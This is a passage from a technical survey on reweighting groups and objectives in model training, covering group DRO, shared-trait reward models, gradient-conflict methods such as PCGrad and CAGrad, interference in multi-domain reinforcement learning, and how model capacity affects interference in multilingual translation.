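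Image classifiers show the same pattern for small groups even without extra weight. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most birds on the matching background. Accuracy for the two mismatched groups was 12 to 13 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with less than 1.5 points lower for the matched groups.

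Switching off up to three of the network's channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points for the mismatched groups but by at most about 2 points for the others. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable, which suggests these channels stored particular training images rather than a general rule. The difference between groups may be partly due to the mismatched groups' low accuracy, since more of their images probably lie close to the decision boundary.

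### Group DRO needs regularization

The most influential evidence on overfitting comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), the paper that popularized group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained image models on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair, and a text model on MultiNLI, where it was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest groups were waterbirds on land (56 of 4,795 images), blond men (1,387 of 162,770) and entailed sentences that contain a negation (1,521 of 206,175).

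They compared standard training with two kinds of stronger regularization. One increased the penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000, and the other stopped training early. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and training | Worst group, pooled | Worst group, group DRO | Average, pooled | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
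| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly. This left almost no training loss for group DRO to redistribute, and it made little difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO was 17 points more accurate on the worst group, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as similar on all three datasets.

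Regularization by itself made pooled training worse for the smallest groups. Under the strong penalty, the pooled Waterbirds model got only 36% of the worst group's training images right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. When a model cannot fit every example, it fits some at the expense of others, and the weights again affect which ones it fits.

The result is mostly a trade-off. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell on all three, by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, so some group must have done worse each time. This is expected when a shortcut works for the majority. In Waterbirds, the background is a useful clue for most birds, so a model that ignores it will probably misclassify a few of them.

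Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before choosing the group with the highest loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant and $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.20 for a group of 100 and 0.07 for a group of 900. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. The adjustment gives still more weight to the groups that a model memorizes most easily, so it depends on regularization to limit memorization.

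Later work found that the early gains from reweighting can disappear without enough regularization. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) gave more weight to small classes, rather than small groups, and fine-tuned pretrained models until their training loss was close to zero. On CelebA and a dataset of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without the extra weight. They attribute this to overfitting on the smallest group within the smaller class. Well-timed early stopping appeared to limit the collapse.

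Discarding data from the larger class avoids this repetition, and it worked well on CelebA. On Waterbirds it did harm, because it also removed about 70% of the already scarce landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise that discards some of the larger class and repeats the smaller one less. On Waterbirds and the toxic comments, it had better worst-group accuracy than either method alone.

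### Reward models built from shared traits

Another way to protect a small group from overfitting is to rely less on its data alone. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so a small group's model has few pairs to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated its film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% to approach parity. That threshold probably depends on the size of the dataset, since 20% of a small dataset may contain fewer pairs than 1% of a large one.

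Their alternative represents each group's reward as a mixture of a few traits. If $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, the reward for group $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u\rangle$$

The model learns the matrix $B$, which defines $K$ traits such as brevity or correctness, from every group's preference pairs. Only the mixing weights $w_u$ are specific to each group. Because these weights sum to one, the model needs to learn only one number per group when there are two traits.

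Mukherjee and colleagues give a bound on the reward error that shrinks with the square root of the total number of preference pairs, whereas the bound for separate reward models shrinks with the square root of the group's own number of pairs. If a minority supplies 1% of the pairs, their bound is about ten times smaller for that group, apart from constants. But it can't hold for every group as stated, because it would be equally small for a group with no pairs, whose mixing weights the data couldn't determine. The error more plausibly has one part that depends on the total number of pairs and another that depends on the group, as in Rolf and colleagues' formula.

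The experiments used simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short text, and the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also short. In the mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority preferred brevity and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step questioning. The table shows each group's average score, where higher is better.

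| Task and minority share | Minority, MaxMin | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin | Majority, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Reviews, 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| Reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
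| Mathematics, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

On the reviews, both groups gained from the shared model at every minority share. On mathematics, both gained at 1% and 10%, but at 15% MaxMin-RLHF was better for both, though only slightly for the majority. At 20%, the shared model helped the majority and harmed the minority. These results fit the idea that a shared model helps most when a group has little data. However, MaxMin-RLHF worked better for the mathematics minority with 1% of the data than with 10%, so differences between training runs may be large.

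Win rates are less favourable than average scores. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each model's responses with those of a model trained on the true rewards. On the reviews, the majority's average score was higher with shared traits at all four shares, but its win rate was lower at three of them. On mathematics with a 5% minority, the minority's win rate rose from 4.9% to 25.3%, while the majority's fell from 30.4% to 9.5%.

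In a third task, on helpful and harmless dialogue, the majority had the lower scores. With a 1% minority, shared traits raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The method therefore hurt the worst-served group, which it is supposed to protect.

In these comparisons, both methods train the language model for whichever group has the lowest estimated reward, but they use different reward models to estimate it. The gains are therefore evidence that sharing structure between groups helps. Without a pooled baseline, they do not show whether reweighting would help every group.

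### An early comparison with ordinary RLHF

Before GR-DPO existed, Zheng, Shen and colleagues tried group DRO in reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023). They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. They had no group labels, so a classifier split the data during training into groups whose average rewards differed as much as possible.

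Their method, group-invariant learning, penalizes this difference in the training objective. On data where the model does poorly, it also relaxes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those from ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed drift penalty. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
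|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 31.0 won, 21.7 lost | 20.9 won, 13.6 lost | 25.9 won, 22.8 lost |
| Relaxed drift penalty only | 31.1 won, 30.1 lost | 23.4 won, 19.5 lost | 29.3 won, 24.4 lost |
| Group-invariant learning | 40.4 won, 25.9 lost | 29.5 won, 6.7 lost | 34.1 won, 17.7 lost |

Group DRO won more often than it lost on all three kinds of prompt, but its lead on summaries was only three points. Zheng and colleagues ran it inside their own framework, so if those runs kept the relaxed drift penalty, that penalty could explain the lead on summaries. Group DRO also reweighted the inferred groups, not the three kinds of prompt, so the table cannot show whether each reweighted group gained.

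Group-invariant learning did even better, but it penalizes differences between groups, and a model can reduce those differences by doing worse on the groups it handles best. The results above used a penalty strength of 0.01. At a strength of 1, the method lost more often than it won on harmful prompts and on summaries.

### Conditions for a held-out gain

The majority gains on unseen pairs only if the model learns something from the minority's pairs that the majority also needs and that pooled training learns poorly. The distance between the groups in the pretrained model's representation, as Alloula and colleagues measured it, roughly indicates how much the groups share. If they are far apart, extra weight on the minority is likely to help only the minority, and the majority needs ample data of its own to lose little from its lower weight.

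The right weight for the minority also depends on how many distinct pairs it supplies. In the example where it supplies 100 of the 1,000 pairs and gets a weight of 0.78, the shared part of the model is less precise than if the developer had trained on a random sample of 200 pairs. To use a weight this high without losing as much precision, the developer would need more pairs from the minority rather than more passes over the same ones.

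Regularization has to stop the model from memorizing those pairs while still letting it learn the shared features. The right strength differs between datasets. Sagawa and colleagues found that early stopping worked on MultiNLI, while a stronger penalty on parameters left worst-group accuracy the same or lower. Average validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because a small group's loss can rise long before the average visibly changes.

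## What gradient conflict does and does not predict

A group's gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest. Comparing two groups' gradients at any point in training shows whether training on one group's pairs also helps the other. The gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means that a small step against one group's gradient lowers that group's loss but raises the other's. Researchers have proposed many ways to remove such conflicts since 2020. But reweighting can hurt the majority even without conflict, and conflict during training is a weak predictor of how well a model will do on new data.

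### The one-step condition

Let $a$ be the gradient of the majority's loss, $b$ the gradient of the minority's, and $w$ the weight on the minority. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,[(1-w)\,a + w\,b]$. If the step is small, the majority's loss falls by about

$$\eta\,\big[(1-w)\,|a|^2 + w\; a\cdot b\big]$$

Raising $w$ changes this at a rate of $\eta\,(a\cdot b - |a|^2)$. Extra weight on the minority therefore speeds up the majority's own progress only if

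$$a\cdot b > |a|^2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \cos(a,b) > \frac{|a|}{|b|}$$

The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Since it cannot exceed 1, the majority gains only if the minority's gradient is longer than the majority's. The minority then gains too, because $a\cdot b$ is smaller than $|b|^2$.

The table shows how fast each group's loss falls per unit of step size when the minority's gradient has length 1.

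| Cosine | Length of a | Majority, w = 0.1 | Majority, w = 0.5 | Minority, w = 0.1 | Minority, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.154 | 0.530 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.440 | 0.316 | 0.620 |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.552 | 0.200 | −0.116 | 0.380 |

The first two rows have the same cosine and no conflict, yet equal weights help the majority in the first and slow it down in the second. This is because the rows differ in how much the model still has to learn from the majority's pairs. A short gradient means there is little left to learn, as in the earlier two-parameter example once the model had learned about clarity. In the third row, the gradients conflict. Pooled training raises the minority's loss, while equal weights lower both losses, though the majority's falls more slowly.

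Conflict also depends on how far training has progressed. At an exact pooled optimum, the weighted sum of the gradients, $(1-w)\,a + w\,b$, is zero, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero. This is true even if the two groups agree about nearly everything. A low cosine late in training may therefore mean only that pooled training has almost finished.

The condition is weaker if a developer adds weight to the minority without taking it from the majority. The majority then progresses faster whenever $a\cdot b$ is positive, but this is because the whole step is larger. In the second row, raising the minority's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping the majority's at 0.9 increases the majority's progress from 0.600 to 0.792. Pooled training with the same total weight, equivalent to a learning rate 1.8 times as high, would increase it to 1.080.

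Whether extra weight on the minority helps the majority on unseen pairs depends on a third gradient, $a'$, the gradient of the majority's held-out loss. The extra weight helps when $a'\cdot b > a'\cdot a$, meaning that the minority's training pairs lower the majority's held-out loss faster than the majority's own training pairs do. Once a model has started to memorize the majority's pairs, $a'\cdot a$ can be close to zero or negative, so the majority can gain on unseen pairs even while the two training gradients conflict.

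### Gradient surgery and conflict-averse descent

The best-known way to remove conflicts is gradient surgery, or PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020. If two gradients conflict, the method removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$a' = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{|b|^2}\,b, \qquad b' = b - \frac{a\cdot b}{|a|^2}\,a$$

The model then steps along the sum of the corrected gradients, $a' + b'$. To first order, this step raises neither loss. With more than two groups, the method corrects each gradient against the others one at a time, in random order.

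With two groups, this amounts to reweighting. If the cosine is $-k$, collecting terms gives

$$a' + b' = \Big(1 + k\,\frac{|b|}{|a|}\Big)\,a + \Big(1 + k\,\frac{|a|}{|b|}\Big)\,b$$

If the gradients are equally long, surgery multiplies both by the same factor, so it lengthens the step without changing its direction. Otherwise it multiplies the shorter gradient by a larger factor. With lengths of 0.2 and 1 and a cosine of −0.3, the multipliers are 2.5 and 1.06. Robust reweighting instead gives more weight to the group with the higher loss, which may not be the group with the shorter gradient. Surgery with two groups only changes their weights, which makes it less surprising that specialized optimizers produced results on the same front as fixed weights in the translation experiments.

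MGDA, an older method, uses the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. A small step against this vector lowers every group's loss, if any step can. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, stays closer to ordinary training, which follows the average gradient $g_0$. CAGrad considers steps that differ from the ordinary one by at most $c\,|g_0|$, and chooses the one that makes the smallest improvement across groups as large as possible. The constant $c$ is between 0 and 1, and $c = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent.

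Both MGDA and gradient surgery can stop at a point where no small step improves every group. Such a point is called Pareto critical, and it need not be on the Pareto front. If even one group has reached its own optimum, the point is Pareto critical, because that group's gradient is zero and no step can improve it further, though the other groups may still have a lot of room to improve.

### Conflict and final performance

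Yu and colleagues argued that gradient conflict does damage only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface is strongly curved. Later work often counted conflicts alone, and these counts were poor predictors of performance. Royer and colleagues, whose image experiments were discussed earlier, found that how often gradients conflicted during training was poorly related to how well the models performed.

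Kurin and colleagues questioned the benefit of removing conflicts. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), they trained on the sum of the task losses with standard regularization and stabilization techniques from single-task training, and matched or beat the specialized optimizers on both supervised and reinforcement learning problems. They suggest that many of these optimizers work mainly as regularizers. If so, a conflict-handling method can beat an under-regularized baseline even if conflict wasn't hurting the baseline.

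*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) found that more gradient conflict was associated with slower progress on the tasks' training losses, as the one-step formula implies, but did not predict how well the models generalized. Early in training, multi-task models already generalized worse than single-task models with similar training loss. Slower optimization alone cannot explain a gap at equal training loss, so removing conflicts would not be expected to close it.

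### A drop in mathematics without overall conflict

The 2026 evidence from language models comes mostly from reinforcement learning on several domains, not from preference pairs. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, described earlier, with 5,120 examples per domain. The table shows benchmark scores after each stage, followed by two alternatives.

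| Training | Code | Math | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.57 | 43.19 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 52.67 | 59.63 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| then Math | 50.69 | 66.49 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| then Questions | 50.99 | 59.90 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| then Writing | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| then a short return to Math | 51.05 | 66.04 | 62.49 | 85.96 |
| All four domains together | 48.61 | 64.80 | 62.11 | 86.97 |

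The mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 57.66, mostly during training on question answering. The cosine similarity between the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero, so Ding and colleagues conclude that overall gradient conflict does not explain the drop.

However, they measured this cosine while training on all four domains together, and in that run the mathematics score ended only two points below that of a model trained on mathematics alone. They did not measure it in the run where the score collapsed. Noise can also produce a measured cosine near zero. If only 1% of each measured gradient's squared length is signal and the rest is independent noise from small batches, a true cosine of 0.5 will be measured as about 0.005.

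Ding and colleagues broke the gradients down by the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer. The gradients for mathematics and question answering consistently conflicted in some blocks and consistently agreed in others, and these effects can cancel in the total. But the cosines within blocks were also small, and Ding and colleagues treat them only as a hint about where the interference occurs.

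Whether training on one domain helps another depends on what the model has already learned. Training the starting model on question answering raised its mathematics score from 43.19 to 55.31, but the same training lowered the score by 6.6 points when it followed training on mathematics. The one-step condition suggests the same pattern, since the effect depends on how much the model still has to learn for one group and whether it can learn that from another group's data.

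### Damage from curvature

Ding and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the change in loss into two terms. If later training moves the parameters by $\delta$, the loss on the earlier domain changes by exactly

$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\bar H\,\delta$$

where $g$ is that domain's gradient before the move and $\bar H$ is a weighted average of the loss's curvature along the way. Gradient conflict concerns only the first term. When a model has just finished training on mathematics, $g$ is close to zero, so the first term is small whatever direction later training takes. The loss can still rise through the second term.

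Suppose a loss is $\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$ and the model is at its minimum, $x = y = 0$. Moving $x$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving $y$ by 0.1 raises it by only 0.005. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so it can't be used to tell the harmful move from the nearly harmless one.

To locate the damage, Ding and colleagues reversed small parts of the changes from question-answering training. They chose neurons that both domains used heavily, that had changed a lot, and that the two domains had pushed in opposite directions. Reverting 1.3% of the units they considered recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics score, whereas reverting a random 1.3% recovered nothing. Without the opposite-direction criterion, recovery fell to 9.6%. Conflict within individual neurons may therefore provide information that the whole-model cosine does not. But the difference between 20.4% and 9.6% is only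 0.7 points on the benchmarks, and each result comes from a single training run. A broader selection that included attention weights covered 9.8% of the units and recovered 57.4%.

The evidence for curvature is partial. At the end of mathematics training, the loss was 4.5 to 7.4 times as curved along the changes in the broader selection as along comparable random directions. By the end of question-answering training, the curvature along those changes had become negative. Ding and colleagues did not measure the average curvature along the whole path, which the formula requires.

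Late in training, a majority group that has nearly finished learning has a small gradient, so the one-step condition is easy to meet. But its loss is also near a minimum, where a large step toward the minority can raise the majority's loss in a way that the cosine between their gradients does not predict. Extra weight on the minority at this stage is safest with a low learning rate.

The short return to mathematics shifts weight toward the worst-affected domain late in training. Compared with the model just before this return, the resulting model scored 8.4 points higher on mathematics, slightly higher on code and question answering, and 0.6 points lower on writing. Compared with training on all domains together, it scored higher on the first three and one point lower on writing. This trade-off is small and could be noise, since the results come from single runs.

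### Supervised and reinforcement training

The training method also affects how much domains interfere. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed example answers, with reinforcement learning on its own answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and programming. When they trained on the four tasks one after another, supervised fine-tuning lowered the starting model's average accuracy by 23.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it by 24.9%. Accuracy on logic puzzles started at 31% and fell to 9% with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 43% with reinforcement learning. When they mixed the tasks, supervised fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 7.4% and reinforcement learning raised it by 12.6%.

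Zhu and colleagues then compared the total parameter changes that each task produced. Under supervised training, the cosines between tasks were about 0.1 or more. Under reinforcement learning they were around 0.00001, roughly the value for two random directions in a model of this size. They attribute the difference partly to scoring each answer against the average for its problem, which cancels any gradient component that all the answers share. For reinforcement learning, they prove an upper bound on the size of the inner product between two tasks' gradients that depends on how much the answers to one problem differ. The upper bound for supervised training depends instead on the full length of the gradients. Neither bound determines whether the inner product is positive or negative.

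A positive cosine between updates is usually taken to mean that the tasks help each other, but some of the supervised updates pointed in similar directions and later stages still damaged earlier skills. Size may matter more than direction here. The supervised updates were about 250 times as long as the reinforcement ones, and if the loss surface were equally curved in both cases, the curvature term would be about 60,000 times as large for the supervised updates.

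Zhu and colleagues also tested how well separate updates combine by training one copy of the model per task and adding the changes together. The combined model kept 94.2% of the single-task models' performance when the copies were trained with reinforcement learning, but only 65.4% when they were trained with supervision.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also reports little interference. It describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained jointly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. This model scored higher than the specialist for each domain on both mathematics benchmarks, both instruction-following benchmarks and the one tool-use benchmark. It scored about two points lower on the two programming benchmarks, and the science results were mixed. The paper infers from these scores that gradient interference is small, but it does not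 measure the gradients in that comparison.

Near-perpendicular updates can therefore accompany either steady improvement, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, or a nine-point drop, as in those by Ding and colleagues. Preference training differs from the training in both sets of experiments. DPO learns from fixed responses, as supervised training does, but it compares two responses to the same prompt, so part of what they have in common cancels, as in reinforcement learning. The cosines from either set of experiments may therefore not hold for DPO.

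### Surgery on individual modules

If gradients conflict only in some parts of the network, correcting the whole gradient at once could miss the conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the PCGrad correction separately to each module. With two domains, this amounts to weighting the domains differently in different parts of the network, which no single pair of fixed domain weights can reproduce.

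Two models were trained on equal amounts of mathematics and general chat. The table gives their average scores on four kinds of benchmark and their overall average.

| Model and method | Math | Chat | Instructions | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Llama, whole-model surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.1 |
| Llama, modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 | 29.3 | 30.2 |
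| Qwen, plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 44.9 |

Either kind of surgery produced most of the improvement in the total, and applying it by module added only 0.1 and 0.7 points. On Llama, modular surgery raised the chat score by 9.4 points and lowered mathematics by 0.6 relative to plain mixing, while whole-model surgery improved all four categories. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third training domain, modular surgery beat plain mixing in every category on Llama, with a total of 32.6 against 27.3.

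These gains are larger than the earlier experiments on images and translation would suggest, but the baseline was weaker. Cai and colleagues varied the share of mathematics in plain mixing only on Qwen, at 10%, 50% and 90%. They took most training settings from earlier work instead of tuning them for each method. A finer sweep of weights and learning rates could recover some of the difference, especially in chat, where scores changed irregularly with the mixture.

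### Conflict handling with preference losses

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted conflict-averse descent to DPO. In their method, RACO, each objective has its own preference pairs and DPO loss, and the user chooses the weights. At every step, RACO computes the weighted gradient and a correction that favours whichever objective is improving least. It then caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it, because the original method can strongly favour an objective that the user considers minor.

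In a small example from the paper, two objectives disagree about every pair, and the user gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

| Method, after 100 steps | Loss, weight 0.05 | Loss, weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Conflict-averse descent | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

None of the three trained models dominates another. Conflict-averse descent had lowered both losses after one step, to 1.39 and 0.39, but this shared gain disappeared as training continued. This is consistent with RACO's convergence proof, which shows that the gradient of the user's weighted loss is zero wherever RACO converges, so weighted-sum training could stop there too. Any lasting advantage over weighted-sum training must come from stopping before convergence, converging to a different point, or performing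 better on unseen data.

Among the preference methods discussed here, RACO has the most thorough comparison with fixed weights. Chen and colleagues trained models with both RACO and weighted-sum DPO at five weightings, from 0.2 to 0.8 on one objective. On summaries of Reddit posts, RACO's results for quality and brevity formed the outermost front with both a 4-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model. The two objectives preferred opposite summaries in 60% of the pairs. On each of these pairs, the scores that Chen and colleagues report for the two objectives add up to one, so any joint improvement must come from the other pairs.

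The safety results were closer. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those from weighted-sum DPO and another method, across four models. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO won 47% to 71% of comparisons, and three of the eight results were below 50%. Chen and colleagues also tuned the constant $c$ for each model family, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.4, a corrected step can be up to 1.4 times as long as the weighted-sum step, so a strict test would also tune the baseline's learning rate at every weighting. RACO beat a sweep of weights on summaries, but these other differences make it hard to tell how much handling conflict helped.

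Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, compared conflict handling directly with group DRO. They built a separate DPO loss for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, so the groups here are objectives and not people. Their method chooses the weights that minimize

$$\Big|\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\nabla L_i}{L_i}\Big|$$

and then applies them to the ordinary gradients. An objective with a high loss and a short gradient gets more weight, because it probably has further to go.

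GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best-rated answer in the dataset. The table shows the change in net win rate (wins minus losses, in percentage points) relative to training with equal weights.

| Objective | Gemma, group DRO | Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen, group DRO | Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −0.6 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Honesty | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
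| Helpfulness | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Truthfulness | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

Group DRO traded some objectives against others on both models, while MGDA-Decoupled improved all four. But these differences are tiny. On Gemma, even a 0.9-point improvement in truthfulness over the starting model was not statistically significant, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues did not test the differences between methods. The only fixed weights they tried were equal, so they did not show that MGDA-Decoupled outperforms tuned fixed weights.

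Their two-parameter demonstration suggests that any real advantage may be speed. The two objectives share the same optimum, which MGDA-Decoupled reached in 265 steps, group DRO in 823 and equal weights in 1,201. Ordinary MGDA stalled after one objective was nearly solved, because it gave almost all the weight to the objective with the vanishing gradient. Since the other three methods reached the same solution, the slower ones were only underfitting before then, which more steps would fix.

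Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, take the opposite approach and allow one objective to get worse for a while. They argue that requiring every objective to improve can trap a model at a poor compromise. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, uses separate reward models and reinforcement learning. If a choice of words scores badly on one objective but well on the others on balance, the method reduces the penalty from that objective, and reduces it more when the gain on the others is larger.

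With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Tan and colleagues' method scored 5.71 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, as rated by a judge model. GAPO, a conflict-avoiding method based on MGDA, scored 5.18 and 8.87. The only comparison with a plain weighted sum uses Tan and colleagues' method with the penalty-shrinking switched off. Rewards for that version levelled off lower during training, but they do not report tuning it separately. The full method was sensitive to the setting that controls how sharply penalties shrink. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the combined reward ranged from 1.66 to 2.72 across five values of that setting.

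If the objectives were groups of people, this rule would work against the aim of robust reweighting, because it would give a minority's objection the least weight when the other groups had the most to gain from overriding it. The proof that the leniency fades relies on the other groups' advantage shrinking as training converges, which need not happen when groups want different answers.

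## How model capacity changes the outcome

Two groups' gradients can conflict even when the groups never disagree, because a small model may lack the parameters to handle both groups' prompts well. A larger model can remove this conflict. Most of the evidence comes from multilingual models, where researchers have varied model size, data and weights separately. This evidence applies only partly to preference training, because developers often train just a small part of a large model.

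### One parameter for two groups, or one each

Suppose group A asks for recipes and likes short answers, while group B asks about contracts and likes long ones. If a single parameter θ sets the length of all the model's answers, the losses could be the ones in the earlier worked example, $(\theta-1)^2$ for A and $(\theta+1)^2$ for B. Changing the weights then lowers one group's loss only by raising the other's. A model with one parameter for recipes and another for contracts can bring both losses to zero under any positive weights, so the front is a single point and reweighting has no effect.

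Most models fall between these extremes. Suppose each group starts with a loss of 0.5 and has two patterns for the model to learn, a major one that lowers the group's loss by 0.3 and a minor one that lowers it by 0.1. The model can learn only some of the four patterns, and training picks those that reduce the weighted loss most. The table compares pooled weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with new weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

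| Room for | A's loss, pooled | B's loss, pooled | A's loss, new weights | B's loss, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pattern | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 patterns | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 patterns | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 patterns | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The new weights help group B and hurt group A until the model has enough capacity to fit both groups fully, after which they change nothing. As capacity grows, B gains less and A loses less, so extra capacity doesn't make reweighting a Pareto gain.

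Increasing capacity can itself produce a Pareto gain. Under pooled weights, going from two patterns to three cuts B's loss from 0.5 to 0.2 and leaves A's unchanged. Similarly, larger models moved the whole Pareto front in Xin and colleagues' translation experiments.

### Interference between languages at four model sizes

The clearest controlled study of capacity is by Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*. They compared a model trained on one language pair with a model of the same size trained on several, and measured the relative difference in test loss:

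$$I = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{joint}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}$$

A negative $I$ means interference, and a positive $I$ means synergy. If the loss is 2.0 when the model trains on Spanish alone and 1.9 when it also trains on other languages, $I$ is 0.05.

Capacity alone can't produce synergy on training loss. A model trained to its optimum only on Spanish already has the lowest Spanish training loss possible at its size, so joint training can at best match it. Synergy has to come from better generalization, or from comparison with a Spanish-only model that had not finished training.

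The four models had the same number of layers but different widths, with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings. In the main experiment, Shaham and colleagues used all 15.2 million English–Spanish sentence pairs and added between an eighth and eight times as much data from French, Czech, Russian and Chinese. When Spanish made up 20% of the data, the two smallest models showed severe interference, the 176-million-parameter model showed none, and the largest model showed significant synergy.

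Adding more data from other languages made interference worse in the two small models but often helped the larger ones. With only 3.8 million Spanish pairs, about 3% of the mix, the largest model's Spanish loss was more than 10% lower than when it was trained on Spanish alone.

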